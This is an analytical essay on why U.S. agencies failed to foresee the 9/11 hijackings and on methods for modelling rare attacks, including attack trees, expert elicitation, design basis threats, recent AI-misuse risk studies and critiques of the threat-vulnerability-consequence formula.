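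The analysts would have done better to treat the motive as uncertain. Suppose they thought there was an 80 per cent chance that any hijackers would want to bargain and a 20 per cent chance that they would want to kill. Suppose also that a hijacking kills 10 people on average if the hijackers want to bargain and 1,000 if they want to kill. The expected toll of a hijacking is then 8 deaths from bargainers (0.8 × 10) and 200 from killers (0.2 × 1,000). An analyst who plans only for bargainers will be right about the motive four times out of five but will overlook 96 per cent of the expected deaths.

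Before the attacks the FAA also gave airlines and airports a CD-ROM that mentioned suicide hijackings. In it, the agency said it had seen no sign of any group "currently thinking in that direction". This was poor reassurance, because no agency was looking for such signs. Between May and 11 September the FAA held 27 security briefings for particular airlines, and none covered suicide hijackings.

Airlines had trained their crews for hijackers who wanted to land and negotiate, with whom it is sensible to cooperate. Passengers on the fourth plane learned by telephone what had happened to the others and fought back, and their plane crashed in a Pennsylvania field before it could reach Washington. Warning crews that hijackers might intend to crash the plane would have taken little effort, and it might have changed how people on the first three planes responded.

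### Signals and noise

The case against the commission's diagnosis starts from Roberta Wohlstetter's *Pearl Harbor* (1962), a study of why Washington did not foresee the Japanese attack despite having a great deal of intelligence about Japan. Wohlstetter, a historian at RAND, distinguished signals, the clues that point to what an enemy is about to do, from noise, the mass of information that points elsewhere. The signals about Hawaii were scattered across several agencies and mixed with a lot of noise suggesting that Japan would move south or into Siberia, so they were easy to recognise only after the attack.

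People who know how something turned out overestimate how foreseeable it was, a tendency psychologists call hindsight bias. *Spying Blind* (Zegart, 2007), a study of the CIA and FBI before the attacks, gives the example of an al-Qaeda telephone call that American intelligence intercepted in the summer of 2001, in which the speakers mentioned a "terrifying" attack using an airplane. The call was one of several million conversations the agencies were intercepting each day, though it now reads like a plain warning.

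Clarke told the 9/11 Commission that a warning about suicide hijackings would have been one more speculative theory among tens of thousands of warnings, probably hundreds of thousands. Pillar said that if analysts had pieced the fragments of intelligence together in the most alarming ways, "the alarm bell would never stop ringing". On 24 May 2001 alone, counterterrorism officials were dealing with alleged plots in Yemen and Italy and a supposed cell in Canada. Most of that summer's reports pointed to attacks overseas, and the commission could not say for certain that any of them concerned the 11 September attacks.

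A regulator can learn very little from frequent mentions of al-Qaeda or bin Laden about which day, airline or method to worry about. Some critics have nevertheless treated the number of warnings as proof of negligence. *What We Don't Know About 9/11 Hurts Us*, a 2005 opinion column in the Los Angeles Times, called it astonishing that 52 of 105 daily intelligence briefings the FAA received before the attacks had mentioned al-Qaeda or bin Laden.

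Sorting true reports from false ones is hard because true ones are so rare. Suppose that 100,000 reports arrive and only one is true. Even a filter that catches 99 per cent of true reports and wrongly flags only 1 per cent of false ones will flag about 1,000 false reports, so each flagged report will have only about a 0.1 per cent chance of being true.

Checking a thousand leads is possible but would take a lot of work. By comparison, in August 2001 the FBI had about 70 full investigations under way that it considered related to bin Laden.

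One way to improve the odds in the same example is to combine reports about the same person. If a second independent report on a suspect also sets off the filter, the chance that the suspect is a real plotter rises to about 9 per cent, and a third raises it to about 91 per cent. Real reports are seldom fully independent, so the gain would be smaller, but a lead that looks worthless in one office can become urgent when combined with leads from two others.

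The other way is to use indicators to reduce the number of reports that go through the filter. Suppose the analysts select 200 reports about flight training, and the true report is among them. The filter now flags about three, and each has a one in three chance of being real. But this works only if the analysts chose flight training in advance. If they watched for a hundred kinds of attack, with 200 reports on each, they would get about 200 flags, each with roughly a 0.5 per cent chance of being real. That is five times better than having no indicators, but still far below one in three.

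Noise is a good explanation of why nobody picked out the right report without indicators. It's a weaker excuse for not having indicators, since they are most useful when there is a lot of noise. But Clarke's point still counts against the idea that one more scenario would have prevented the attacks.

Much therefore depends on which few dangers officials choose to watch for. The economist Thomas Schelling blamed Pearl Harbor on a "poverty of expectations" in his foreword to Wohlstetter's book, meaning a routine obsession with a few dangers that were more familiar than likely. Pillar described a similar pattern in the 1990s, when almost every American exercise in responding to terrorism simulated a chemical or biological attack.

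### Were organisation and policy more to blame?

Zegart argues that American intelligence agencies failed because they did not adapt to the end of the Cold War. To avoid judging by hindsight, she looked at what people were saying before the attacks. Between 1991 and 2001, a dozen major unclassified studies made 340 recommendations for improving the intelligence agencies. The government fully carried out 35 and took no action on 268.

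The FBI declared terrorism its top priority in 1998, but three years later only 6 per cent of its staff worked on it. Its computers could not search case files for the words "flight training school". The CIA assigned only five analysts to bin Laden. Its Counterterrorist Center set up a branch for strategic assessments in July 2001, but the branch's new chief did not start work until 10 September.

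This explanation best fits the case of Khalid al-Mihdhar, one of the men who hijacked the plane that hit the Pentagon. By January 2000 the CIA knew his full name and passport number, and that he had a visa for the United States. It did not put him on the State Department's watchlist until late August 2001 because, according to Zegart, the agency had never been in the habit of watchlisting al-Qaeda operatives. The FBI then gave the search for him to one agent, who had never handled a counterterrorism lead and had 30 days to begin.

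The CIA had already singled out al-Mihdhar from the mass of other intelligence, and nobody needed to imagine a plane hitting a building to watchlist him or look for him. His case shows how much depends on bringing reports together, because the CIA had the visa information and the FBI had the people who could have looked for him. Even so, the 9/11 Commission doubted that watchlisting him would by itself have prevented the attacks. He was not one of the pilots, and al-Qaeda coped when other operatives failed to get into the country.

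Zegart is also sceptical of blaming individual leaders. Clarke and others contrasted the summer of 2001 with December 1999, when senior officials met daily about terrorism and the authorities foiled a plot to bomb Los Angeles airport. But the arrest that exposed the plot happened because Diana Dean, a customs inspector whom nobody had told to watch for terrorists, noticed a nervous driver coming off a ferry from Canada.

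Pillar defends the intelligence agencies and puts more of the blame on policy. He distinguishes tactical warning of a particular plot from strategic warning about which kinds of groups are dangerous and what they may attack. He thinks tactical warning will always be rare, and that the agencies did well at strategic warning. George, a former colleague, reviewed Pillar's 2011 book in a CIA journal under the title *In Defense of Irrelevance*. He says Pillar calls the charge of failed imagination nonsense and the early reporting on al-Qaeda a model of strategic warning. George objects that Pillar says almost nothing about what senior intelligence managers might have done differently.

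Pillar has a stake in this argument because he wrote the passage, published a few months before the attacks, that the 9/11 Commission quoted as an example of discounting "catastrophic" terrorism. His record of strategic warning also has a large gap. The commission found that the agencies' 1997 update of their 1995 estimate gave bin Laden three sentences in six pages and did not mention al-Qaeda. The agencies produced no further national estimate on terrorism before the attacks, although they wrote good papers on particular aspects of al-Qaeda.

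But Pillar's account explains the lack of defences better than Zegart's does. The 1995 estimate named civil aviation as an attractive target in the United States, and officials took that warning to the airlines in person. Pillar argues that the response was weak because countries pay for expensive security after a tragedy, and seldom because of a forecast. American domestic aviation had seen almost no terrorism for many years. The commission listed several changes that a serious study of suicide hijacking might have suggested, including stronger cockpit doors and air marshals on domestic flights. These would have cost money, and some of the other changes would have inconvenienced passengers. In an essay summarised in *The Future of Intelligence* (Immerman, Betts and colleagues, 2023), the former CIA analyst Stephen Marrin also attributes the problem more to policy than to intelligence.

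The federal judge Richard Posner took the gloomier view that little could have been done. His *Preventing Surprise Attacks* (2005) called the commission's analysis superficial and its proposals for reorganising intelligence unsound. *Reading Richard Posner's Preventing Surprise Attacks* (Anderson 2005) reports that Posner thinks there are strong limits on preventing serious surprise attacks, and that the United States had probably already reached them. This is plausible for the summer's vague threat reports, but it is hard to believe that the FBI had reached those limits when it could not search its own files.

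Falkenrath (2004), in *The 9/11 Commission Report*, makes the narrower criticism that the commission never explains how different policies could have prevented the attacks. This criticism is hard to answer. Even Clarke admitted that the attacks would still have happened if the Bush administration had accepted his policy advice at once.

*Blindsided?* (Parker and Stern, 2002), an early study that drew on research into strategic surprise, looked for psychological, organisational and political causes together. This seems right, because the explanations apply to different steps. A failure of imagination, in the commission's institutional sense, best explains why the Counterterrorist Center had no analysis of aircraft as weapons and no indicators. Organisation best explains what happened to al-Mihdhar's visa and the Phoenix memo, and policy best explains the cockpit doors. The FAA's error about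 motive fits none of these well, since its analysts had imagined the right attack but discounted it because they misjudged what hijackers would want.

Some of the missing steps would also have been easier than others. A few analysts could have written a red-team study and a list of indicators within weeks. Fitting stronger cockpit doors to thousands of airliners would have required a regulator willing to order the work and airlines willing to pay for it, and even a very good study would probably not have persuaded them.

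## How is a threat model of a rare attack built?

To build the kind of threat model the Counterterrorist Center lacked, an analyst first chooses a harm, classifies the possible attackers, writes scenarios and splits each scenario into steps. The analyst then looks for the binding constraint, which is the step attackers find hardest and whose removal would raise the risk most. Finally, the analyst estimates the chance that an attacker completes each step, states how uncertain those estimates are, and names the evidence that would change them.

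Published methods divide the work differently but include much the same tasks. McGill (2008), in *Critical Asset and Portfolio Risk Analysis for Homeland Security*, proposed six phases for protecting infrastructure, from identifying scenarios to weighing the costs and benefits of defences. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) also has six steps and ends with a simulation of the total risk. A companion paper, *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025), notes that AI researchers often build scenarios and estimate risks in separate streams of work. This separation is a problem because a government can't tell from scenarios without numbers which danger to deal with first, and people who estimate risks without scenarios tend to measure whatever they have data on.

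### Harm, attackers and scenarios

The harm being modeled determines which attackers and evidence are relevant. Two state AI laws, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, set the threshold for catastrophic risk at more than 50 people dead or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in damage (Anterola, Ball et al., *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, 2026). *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) gives several million deaths as an example. Attacks that kill 50 people have a long record, but no non-state actor has killed a million people in one attack, so a model of that harm has to rest almost entirely on reasoning about the steps such an attack would require.

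Analysts then sort attackers by resources and motive. In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) used a five-level scale of capability, from hobbyist hackers to the most capable state agencies. They did not use a scale for motive because they thought they could infer it from the type of attacker and the method. That is tolerable for cybercrime, where the usual motive is money, but it would be risky in a model of mass killing. In 1999, for example, the FAA's analysts assumed that hijackers would want to bargain, but the September 11 hijackers did not.

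Five kinds of attacker, four kinds of target and seven kinds of method give 140 possible scenarios. Murray and colleagues cut their scenarios to nine by favouring kinds of attack that had happened before, dropping unrealistic ones, keeping only those where they expected AI to help noticeably, and removing near-duplicates.

Favouring attacks that have happened before is sensible for common crimes but dangerous for rare attacks. A team that followed this rule in 2000 might well have ruled out a suicide hijacking of an airliner, because no terrorist group had yet crashed one into a building. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that wholly new kinds of attack need a different approach.

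One approach is red teaming, which starts from what an attacker wants and so can identify an attack that nobody has tried, as Jenkins's team did for the World Trade Center. A red team exercise on paper costs little, but it tends to produce more scenarios than anyone can prepare for, and it can't show how often real attackers would attempt them.

### Splitting a scenario into steps

There is no record of an attack that has never happened, but there is often evidence about its parts. Engineers faced the same problem with nuclear accidents. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) traces the solution to the Reactor Safety Study, which the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission published in 1975. Its analysts estimated the chance of a catastrophic reactor failure by combining the chances of many smaller failures.

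The study used event trees and fault trees. An event tree starts from one event, such as a loss of coolant, and splits wherever a safeguard may work or fail, with a probability on every branch. A fault tree starts from the disaster and works back to the combinations of failures that could cause it. An attack tree applies the same backward reasoning to a deliberate act, with the attacker's goal at the top and the ways of reaching it underneath.

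An event tree for a suicide hijacking would start with a group deciding to try and branch at each obstacle: recruiting people willing to die, getting on board, taking the cockpit and steering to the target. An attack tree would start from the crash and work back to what it requires, such as someone to fly the plane. The attackers could force the crew to do it, as the Karachi hijackers of 1986 intended, or bring their own pilot.

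Branches can combine in several ways, and Murray and colleagues use three:

- **AND:** the attacker must succeed at every branch
- **OR:** one success is enough, and the attacker can try every branch
- **CHOICE:** one success is enough, but the attacker can try only one branch

Suppose a step in an attack has three routes, each with an independent 20 per cent chance of working. An attacker who can try all three has about a 49 per cent chance of getting through (1 − 0.8³). An attacker who can try only one has a 20 per cent chance, and one who needs all three to work has a chance below 1 per cent. Anterola and colleagues warn that analysts who assign one small probability to a step with several routes will underestimate the risk.

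### A worked example

In an invented example, an attack has five steps, and the attackers must pass all of them. Ten groups attempt it in a decade. The first column of numbers gives their chance of passing each step, and the other two show what happens if a new tool becomes available.

| | No tool | Tool helps only with the hardest step | Tool raises every step by half |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.75 |
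| Step 2 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.45 |
| Step 3 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| Step 4 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| Step 5 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| Success per attempt | 0.006 | 0.018 | 0.046 |
| At least one success in ten attempts | 6% | 17% | 37% |

Without the tool, each attempt has a 6 in 1,000 chance of success (0.5 × 0.3 × 0.2 × 0.5 × 0.4). The chance that all ten attempts fail is 0.994 to the power of 10, or about 94 per cent, so the chance of at least one success is about 6 per cent.

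Step 3 limits the success rate most because it is the hardest step and so has the most room to improve. Making step 3 certain would multiply the success rate by five, while making step 1 certain would only double it. Tripling the probability of step 3 triples the success rate, and tripling that of any other step would do the same if it were possible.

The tool in the last column multiplies the chance of success at each of five steps by only 1.5, but it multiplies the chance of overall success by about 7.6 (1.5 to the power of 5). This matters for a general-purpose technology such as AI, because a tester who looked at one step at a time would see five modest improvements and might conclude that the tool was fairly harmless.

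Multiplying the chances of each step can also be reassuring. If one step has a 1 in 1,000 chance of success, perfect help with all the others cannot raise the attack's overall chance above that. Anterola and colleagues apply this argument to biological attacks, where some steps depend mainly on information and others on materials or tacit knowledge (practical skill that is hard to pass on in writing). Help with information may not raise the overall chance much while the other steps stay very hard. But they think automated laboratories and biological design tools are already making those steps easier, so they consider the reassurance temporary.

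### What the multiplication assumes

Multiplying the chances of passing each step gives exactly the right result if each chance is for attackers who have already passed all the earlier steps. The steps don't have to be independent. Analysts assume independence when they use the average chance for all attackers at each step, often because no better figure exists.

The error can be large. Suppose one attempt in ten comes from a skilled group with a 90 per cent chance of success at each step, and the other nine come from weaker groups that bring the averages across all ten to 0.5, 0.3, 0.2, 0.5 and 0.4. An analyst who multiplies the averages still gets 0.006. But the skilled group succeeds 59 per cent of the time (0.9 to the power of 5), so the true rate across all attempts is about 0.061, ten times higher, and nearly all of it comes from the skilled group.

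The best reason to classify attackers before estimating anything is that treating the skilled group separately avoids most of the error. Murray and colleagues also asked their experts to estimate the chance of passing each step given success at the previous one.

AI makes it harder to justify treating the steps of an attack as independent, because an AI model that is good at one step is probably good at others. Jackson and colleagues say that most current risk models assume independence, and that the assumption is "rarely justified". But estimating the connections is laborious, because the number of pairs that might be related rises from 10 with five quantities to 45 with ten.

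The example also assumes that the ten attempts are independent of each other. Real attackers read about earlier failures, and so do the police.

### Estimating the steps and the uncertainty

Evidence about a step in an attack can come from experiments, past incidents or expert judgement, but the rarest attacks have few past incidents. Anterola and colleagues put the base rate of successful sophisticated biological attacks in the modern era at effectively zero, so an analyst has to ask how a hypothetical attacker would fare.

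Expert elicitation is a structured way of turning specialists' judgement into probabilities. Murray and colleagues approached 43 cybersecurity specialists, of whom nine took part. For each quantity, the experts gave a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and how confident they were that the true value lay between them. They discussed their reasons in an online workshop run by experienced forecasters, then made new estimates on their own. Revising estimates after hearing others' reasons is the core of the Delphi method.

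Building a threat model is slow. For a single scenario, a ransomware attack on a small firm, a full set of estimates covered ten quantities at five levels of AI ability, or 50 estimates per expert. The researchers saved some effort by skipping steps that attackers already passed at least 85 per cent of the time.

Experts also differ in how well they judge their own uncertainty. Someone whose estimate is far from everyone else's should usually give a wider range, but the correlation between that distance and the width of the range varied from 0.8 for one expert to 0.08 for another. One expert gave a figure that was a third of the baseline for a quantity that AI was supposed to increase, and seems to have overlooked that baseline.

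Small uncertainties about each step compound into a large uncertainty about the whole attack. In the worked example, suppose the estimated probability of each of the five steps could be too high or too low by a factor of 1.5. If all five errors are in the same direction, the true success rate could be as low as 0.0008 or as high as 0.046, and the chance of at least one success in ten attempts could range from under 1 per cent to 37 per cent. Unrelated errors would partly cancel, narrowing the likely range for the success rate to roughly 0.0024 to 0.015, but experts who read the same reports and share the same assumptions may well make the same mistakes.

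Analysts usually estimate the combined range with Monte Carlo simulation. A computer picks a value for each quantity from the range the experts gave, multiplies the values, and repeats this thousands of times. The spread of the results shows how uncertain the final estimate is. Murray and colleagues took all the values in each run from a single expert, so that a consistently pessimistic expert's estimates were kept together and not mixed with those of other experts.

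The last step is to say in advance what would change the estimate. Murray and colleagues did this by tying their estimates to two standard tests of AI ability, one with 40 hacking exercises and the other with 40 real software vulnerabilities. When a new AI model solves harder tasks, anyone can look up the experts' estimate for that level of ability. This is better than waiting for an incident and then arguing about what it means, but the tests have to measure the right skills. Neither test covers deceiving people, for example, although several of the scenarios depend on it.

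### The design basis threat

Nuclear regulators use threat models without publishing a probability of attack. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Design-basis threat (DBT)* defines the term as a description of the "type, composition, and capabilities of an adversary" that a security system must protect against. A power company has to show that its guards and barriers could defeat that adversary, but it doesn't have to know how likely an attack is.

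Somebody still has to decide how strong those attackers are. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission keeps their number secret, but it explained how it chose the number in *Design Basis Threat* (2007), the rule that updated the description after 11 September. The agency's staff analysed the size of terrorist groups in hundreds of attacks, including a few unusually large ones, and studied terrorists' training manuals and attacks on guarded sites.

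Even counting past attackers required judgement. Some members of the public wanted plants to prepare for 19 attackers, the number on 11 September. The agency replied that the US government's terrorism report for 2001 had counted four separate but coordinated hijackings, while the FBI had counted one act by four teams. If the hijackings are counted separately, the largest group had five members.

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission says that the design basis threat is not a worst case, because there is no limit to the attacks people can imagine. Its staff consider tactics that potential attackers have used, discussed or trained for, which is a broader test than past attacks alone. This test might have led them to consider suicide hijacking before 2001, since plotters had discussed it, but only if someone had passed reports of those discussions to the staff.

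The agency left attacks from the air out of the description. About 820 comments on the proposed rule supported surrounding reactors with steel beams and cables, or a similar barrier, to stop an airliner. The agency answered that shooting down planes was a job for the armed forces and that private guards could not reasonably do it. It rejected the barriers and ordered plants to prepare to limit the damage from a crash. Charlie Maikish had reasoned similarly when he planned for evacuation at the World Trade Center.

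The design basis threat is therefore partly a decision about who is responsible for what. An agency can leave an attack out because it is unlikely or because the agency thinks someone else should deal with it, so the description is not a complete list of serious dangers.

Red teams test whether a plant meets the standard. The Congressional Research Service's *Nuclear Power Plant Security and Vulnerabilities* (2012) describes "force-on-force" exercises, in which a mock adversary force from outside the plant stages an attack. A 2005 law requires one at each plant at least once every three years. The mock attackers can study the defences first, then attack as one group or split up. These exercises provide direct evidence about the success rate of attackers with a given level of skill, but not about the attempt rate, because the red team is assigned to attack.

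### What recent AI risk models have found

Murray and colleagues modeled nine scenarios, from amateur phishing to espionage by a state. For each, they multiplied the number of attackers, the number of attempts each makes per year, the chance that an attempt succeeds and the financial damage per success. They compared a world without useful AI to one where attackers had the best AI of October 2025 and one where AI could solve every task in the two benchmarks.

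The AI of October 2025 raised the expected damage in seven of the nine scenarios, but this evidence is weakened by the researchers' decision to keep only scenarios in which they expected AI to help. In some scenarios AI mainly brought in more attackers, and in others it mainly improved their chances or made attacks more damaging. It did not consistently help beginners more than experts. Risk rose much further when AI could solve every task, and models have improved a great deal since the study.

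To save time, the researchers had a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, play five different experts and produce the estimates for eight of the nine scenarios. They could compare it with the human panel only on the ransomware scenario. Its estimates of probabilities were within 6 per cent of the humans' on average, but its estimates of quantities such as the number of attackers were up to 70 per cent lower. These differences grew when the estimates were multiplied together, and the increase in total risk was sometimes more than ten times greater on the humans' figures.

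Expected damage fell in the other two scenarios, state espionage and ransomware against large firms. The explanation in the language model's output was that AI tools would hinder skilled attackers. But part of the fall came from the method, so it would be unwise to conclude from it that AI makes spies less dangerous. The language model's ranges were often narrower and more symmetrical than the baseline's, which removed some of the very high values and lowered the average.

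The study also assumed that attackers could get around every safeguard on the AI and that defenders did nothing new in response. Both assumptions raise the estimates. The study measured harm in money rather than deaths. For mass-casualty attacks, it is mainly useful as a demonstration of the method, and the researchers advise against using the exact numbers for decisions.

Anterola and colleagues tried to apply the same structure to biological attacks. They could list the stages and say which were mainly informational, but they sensibly stopped before estimating a total because they found the evidence too thin to support one.

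Chin maps pathways for six risks, including weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control over AI, without using numbers. Each pathway runs from a hazard through an event to its consequences. For chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons, the hazard is an AI model with relevant abilities, the event is the release of an agent, and the consequence is mass injury and death. Such a map helps identify places to intervene, but it can't show which pathway is the most dangerous.

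In their study of small wars and catastrophic terrorism, Kempkey and colleagues rate how likely each term in the formula for expected harm is to rise, using the verbal scale of British intelligence analysts. On that scale, "likely or probable" means roughly 55 to 75 per cent, and "realistic possibility" means roughly 40 to 50 per cent.

| Pathway | Attempt rate rises | Success rate rises | Severity rises | Confidence |
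|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fighters bring skills from war zones | Unlikely | Highly likely | Realistic possibility | Moderate |
| AI helps to plan attacks | Likely or probable | Likely or probable | Realistic possibility | Moderate |
| AI helps groups to coordinate | Realistic possibility | Realistic possibility | Realistic possibility | Low |

These ratings are for the future, as AI improves, and assume that violent groups get access to capable systems. The near-term ratings are lower. For AI-assisted planning, a rise in attempts or success is only a realistic possibility, and a rise in severity is unlikely, because attackers still have to obtain materials and avoid detection. Confidence is low for coordination because nobody has yet seen AI enable a partnership between groups that could not have formed without it.

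Overall, Kempkey and colleagues judge that more such wars would be "likely or probable" to increase the expected harm from catastrophic terrorism. But a "likely" rise may be small, so the ratings are a poor way to rank the pathways. A 90 per cent chance of a 1 per cent rise in the success rate would raise the expected success rate by only 0.9 per cent, while a 40 per cent chance of a tenfold rise would multiply it by 4.6 (0.4 × 10 + 0.6 × 1), despite its weaker rating. Kempkey and colleagues also warn that the spread of AI drives several pathways at once, so adding them up may count the same trend twice.

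### Do such numbers give false precision?

Critics of these models can fairly object that multiplying five guesses produces another guess, even if it looks like a measurement. Participants in Jackson and colleagues' workshop doubted that complicated models were worth building with the data available, and the paper warns that extra detail can create "a false sense of accuracy". Murray co-wrote the paper, so some of this criticism comes from people who build the models.

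Jackson and colleagues list other unsolved problems. Most threat models describe one attack against fixed defences, although attackers and defences both keep changing. The models also cover only some of the possible scenarios, so their total risk estimates may be closer to a minimum than to a best estimate. If researchers use language models in place of experts, they are relying on AI to assess the danger of AI.

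The hardest problem is checking the results. Insurers can compare a model of floods with records of floods, but there are no records of catastrophic AI-enabled attacks, and the purpose of modeling them is to prevent them. Researchers can test whether a model is consistent and how much its answer depends on each assumption, but neither test can show that the answer is right.

Murray and colleagues argue for publishing numbers because numbers let experts find exactly where they disagree. Two people who both call an attack "unlikely" may not notice that one means 1 in 10 and the other 1 in 1,000. If they have to put a number on each of the five steps, they may find that they agree on four and can look for evidence on the fifth.

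Comparisons of risk are also more reliable than estimates of total risk. In the worked example, tripling the figure for step 3 triples the risk, whether the risk started at 0.006 or a tenth of that. Jackson and colleagues point out that two models can disagree widely about annual damage but still rank the possible defences in the same order, and that ranking is often all a decision requires. McGill likewise argues that analysts can give useful advice without precise estimates.

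The objection is much stronger when a law or a company sets a limit on acceptable risk, because totals matter then. A reasonable test is whether the decision would change anywhere within the plausible range. Anterola and colleagues estimate, using inputs they call illustrative, that cyberattacks using a capable AI model open to the public would add about $68 billion a year in damage. That figure depends on an estimate of the damage from all cybercrime, which could be anywhere from $100 billion to $1 trillion. Even at the bottom of that range, the added damage would be about $14 billion, far above the $1 billion threshold they took from the California law.

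The conclusion is less secure than this makes it look, because the law's threshold applies to damage from a single incident, while the estimate adds up a year of attacks around the world. A thousand thefts of $14 million each would produce the same total, even though none of them would be a catastrophe.

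## Can risk be calculated when the attacker adapts to the defence?

Risk can be only partly calculated when the attacker adapts to the defence. Analysts can estimate how much harm an attack would do and how often a defence would stop it, but the chance of any particular attack depends on people who may study the defence before they choose. After 2001 the US government calculated the risk of terrorism with a formula that had worked well for floods and reactors, where the hazard does not adapt to the defence. Critics argued for years over whether the results meant anything.

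### The formula and its origin

The formula is usually written:

Risk = Threat × Vulnerability × Consequence

These three terms are the attempt rate, success rate and severity from the formula for expected harm under other names, except that threat here means the chance of an attack on a particular target by a particular method. *Risk Analysis for Critical Asset Protection* (McGill, Ayyub and Kaminskiy, 2007) describes the formula that combines them as the basis of many methods for assessing security risks.

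The National Research Council advises the US government on science. Its *Review of the Department of Homeland Security's Approach to Risk Analysis* (2010) suggests that the first people to calculate risk from threat, vulnerability and consequence may have been forecasting floods on the Thames in the nineteenth century. For a flood, the threat is how often the river reaches a given flow, the vulnerability is the chance that the levee fails at that flow, and the consequence is the damage behind the levee. Hydrologists have decades of river records and can compare their predictions with later floods. Even so, mature assessments are commonly uncertain by a factor of 3 to 10.

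Floods involve some feedback too, since a better levee encourages people to build behind it, which increases the damage a flood can do. But floods, unlike attackers, do not choose targets for their weak defences.

The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) adopted this approach from engineers. According to *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts* (Brown and Cox, 2011), Congress urged the new department to work with the national laboratories, which proposed probabilistic methods developed from studies of reactor accidents.

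### The Bioterrorism Risk Assessment

In 2004 a presidential directive told DHS to assess biological threats every two years. The first assessment, the Bioterrorism Risk Assessment of 2006, ranked 28 pathogens by risk. Parnell, Borio and colleagues (2008) describe the method in *Scientists Urge DHS to Improve Bioterrorism Risk Assessment*. Dozens of experts estimated the chance of each step in an event tree, such as terrorists choosing a certain target, choosing a certain pathogen and obtaining it. Separate models estimated the casualties at the end of each branch.

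The National Research Council reviewed the assessment at DHS's request and published a damning report in 2008. Its committee objected mainly that the experts had treated terrorists' decisions as random events with fixed probabilities, like equipment failures. The committee wrote that the probability of an adversary's choice "should be an output of analysis, not an input".

An invented example shows how much this can matter. Attackers have 100 possible plans, of which 99 would kill 10 people each and one would kill 3,000. If they choose at random, the expected toll is about 40. If they want to kill as many people as possible and can identify the deadliest plan, the expected toll is 3,000.

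Parnell and colleagues, who all sat on the committee, applied the argument to 11 September. Experts would have given a small probability to al-Qaeda choosing the World Trade Center and another to it using planes, and multiplying the two would have made the risk look insignificant. This criticism of multiplying probabilities is a little unfair, because a hundred plans with a 1 per cent chance each still add up to certainty, and an analyst who adds them all up will still see the danger. The mistake is to dismiss the plans one at a time, or to spread the probability over them without asking what the attackers want.

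The committee also found plain mathematical errors and a model of disease spread that required data nobody had. DHS had published only relative scores, so readers could see which pathogen ranked highest but not how large a risk it posed. The assessment also calculated the harm from a series of attacks as if nothing would change after the first.

The committee advised DHS not to base decisions on the assessment until it had fixed these problems. Two years later, a second National Research Council committee called the department's response "incremental" and wanted much deeper change. It thought threat, vulnerability and consequence were sensible headings for breaking down a risk, but it objected to multiplying them for terrorism, because a choice that affects one also changes the others.

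### Guarding one target can move the attack to another

Suppose a country can guard only one of two targets at a time. A successful attack would cause 100 units of harm at the first target and 80 at the second. Attacks succeed half the time against an unguarded target and one time in ten against a guarded one. In the past, 90 per cent of attacks were on the first target and 10 per cent on the second.

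With no guards, the formula gives an expected loss per attack of 49 (0.9 × 0.5 × 100 + 0.1 × 0.5 × 80). Guarding the first target appears to cut this to 13 (0.9 × 0.1 × 100 + 0.1 × 0.5 × 80). But if the attackers see the guards and all go to the second target, the loss is 40 (0.5 × 80).

The guards still help, but they save 9 units rather than 36. If they cost the equivalent of 20, a planner using the formula would buy them and leave the country worse off. Guarding the first target could even raise the expected loss, from 51 to 60, if the second target were worth 120 and most attackers had overlooked it.

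If the guards can move, they can do better by spending 7 days in every 12 at the first target and the other 5 at the second, in an order that nobody outside can predict. The expected loss from an attack is then about 27 whichever target the attackers choose, so they gain nothing by switching. Game theorists call such a schedule a mixed strategy.

| Expected loss per attack | No guards | Guards always at the first target | Guards move unpredictably |
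|---|---|---|---|
| Attackers keep to their old pattern | 49 | 13 | 27 |
| Attackers choose the target with the highest expected loss | 50 | 40 | 27 |

Between the two rows, the loss with fixed guards rises steadily with the share of attackers who switch. Fixed guards are better if fewer than about half of the first target's usual attackers would switch, and moving guards are better if more would. The country can therefore choose by judging whether more or fewer than about half would switch, without forecasting the exact share.

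Attackers can change their plans in response to a defence, which the *DHS Risk Lexicon* calls "threat shifting". *Risk Reduction and Deterrence* notes that the term covers a change of either place or tactics. The National Academies' *Improving the Department of Homeland Security's Biological Threat Risk Assessment*, a chapter of the 2008 review, gives the example of terrorists who turn from hijacking planes to bombing them. Attackers can also keep the same target and change the route. The bomb that destroyed Pan Am Flight 103 was in a bag checked in at Malta, where security was minimal. Staff at Frankfurt and London did not inspect the bag because they assumed that it had been inspected in Malta.

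But many attackers are less flexible. The man who attacked a Federal Express crew in 1994 wanted to hit that company's headquarters, and guards there would probably not have led him to attack another firm's instead. Al-Qaeda could have changed its targets in 2001 fairly easily, but not its method, because it had already spent time training pilots. McGill and colleagues cite several game-theoretic studies in which attackers move towards softer targets, but those studies assume that attackers are rational, so they are weak evidence of how often real attackers switch.

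McGill and colleagues' method allows for partial switching by giving more weight to targets that offer the attacker a higher expected gain. If attacks in the example split in proportion to expected loss, guarding the first target would send 80 per cent of them to the second, and the loss would be 34.

### When the attacker knows more than the defender

Switching is the simplest problem with the formula. Cox (2008), in *Some Limitations of “Risk = Threat × Vulnerability × Consequence”*, raised several others. The most basic is that the three factors are often correlated. For example, a stadium that holds 10,000 people one day in ten and is otherwise empty has an average crowd of 1,000. If attackers come only on match days, an analyst who multiplies averages will get a tenth of the true risk.

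In that case, a careful analyst could look up the fixtures. Brown and Cox constructed a harder case, in which the defender's records are accurate but misleading. There are two types of attack, A and B, and some attackers are much more skilled than others.

| Successes / attempts | Attack A | Attack B |
|---|---|---|
| Skilled attackers | 500 / 1,000 (50%) | 10 / 11 (91%) |
| Ordinary attackers | 5 / 100 (5%) | 100 / 1,000 (10%) |
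| All attackers | 505 / 1,100 (46%) | 110 / 1,011 (11%) |

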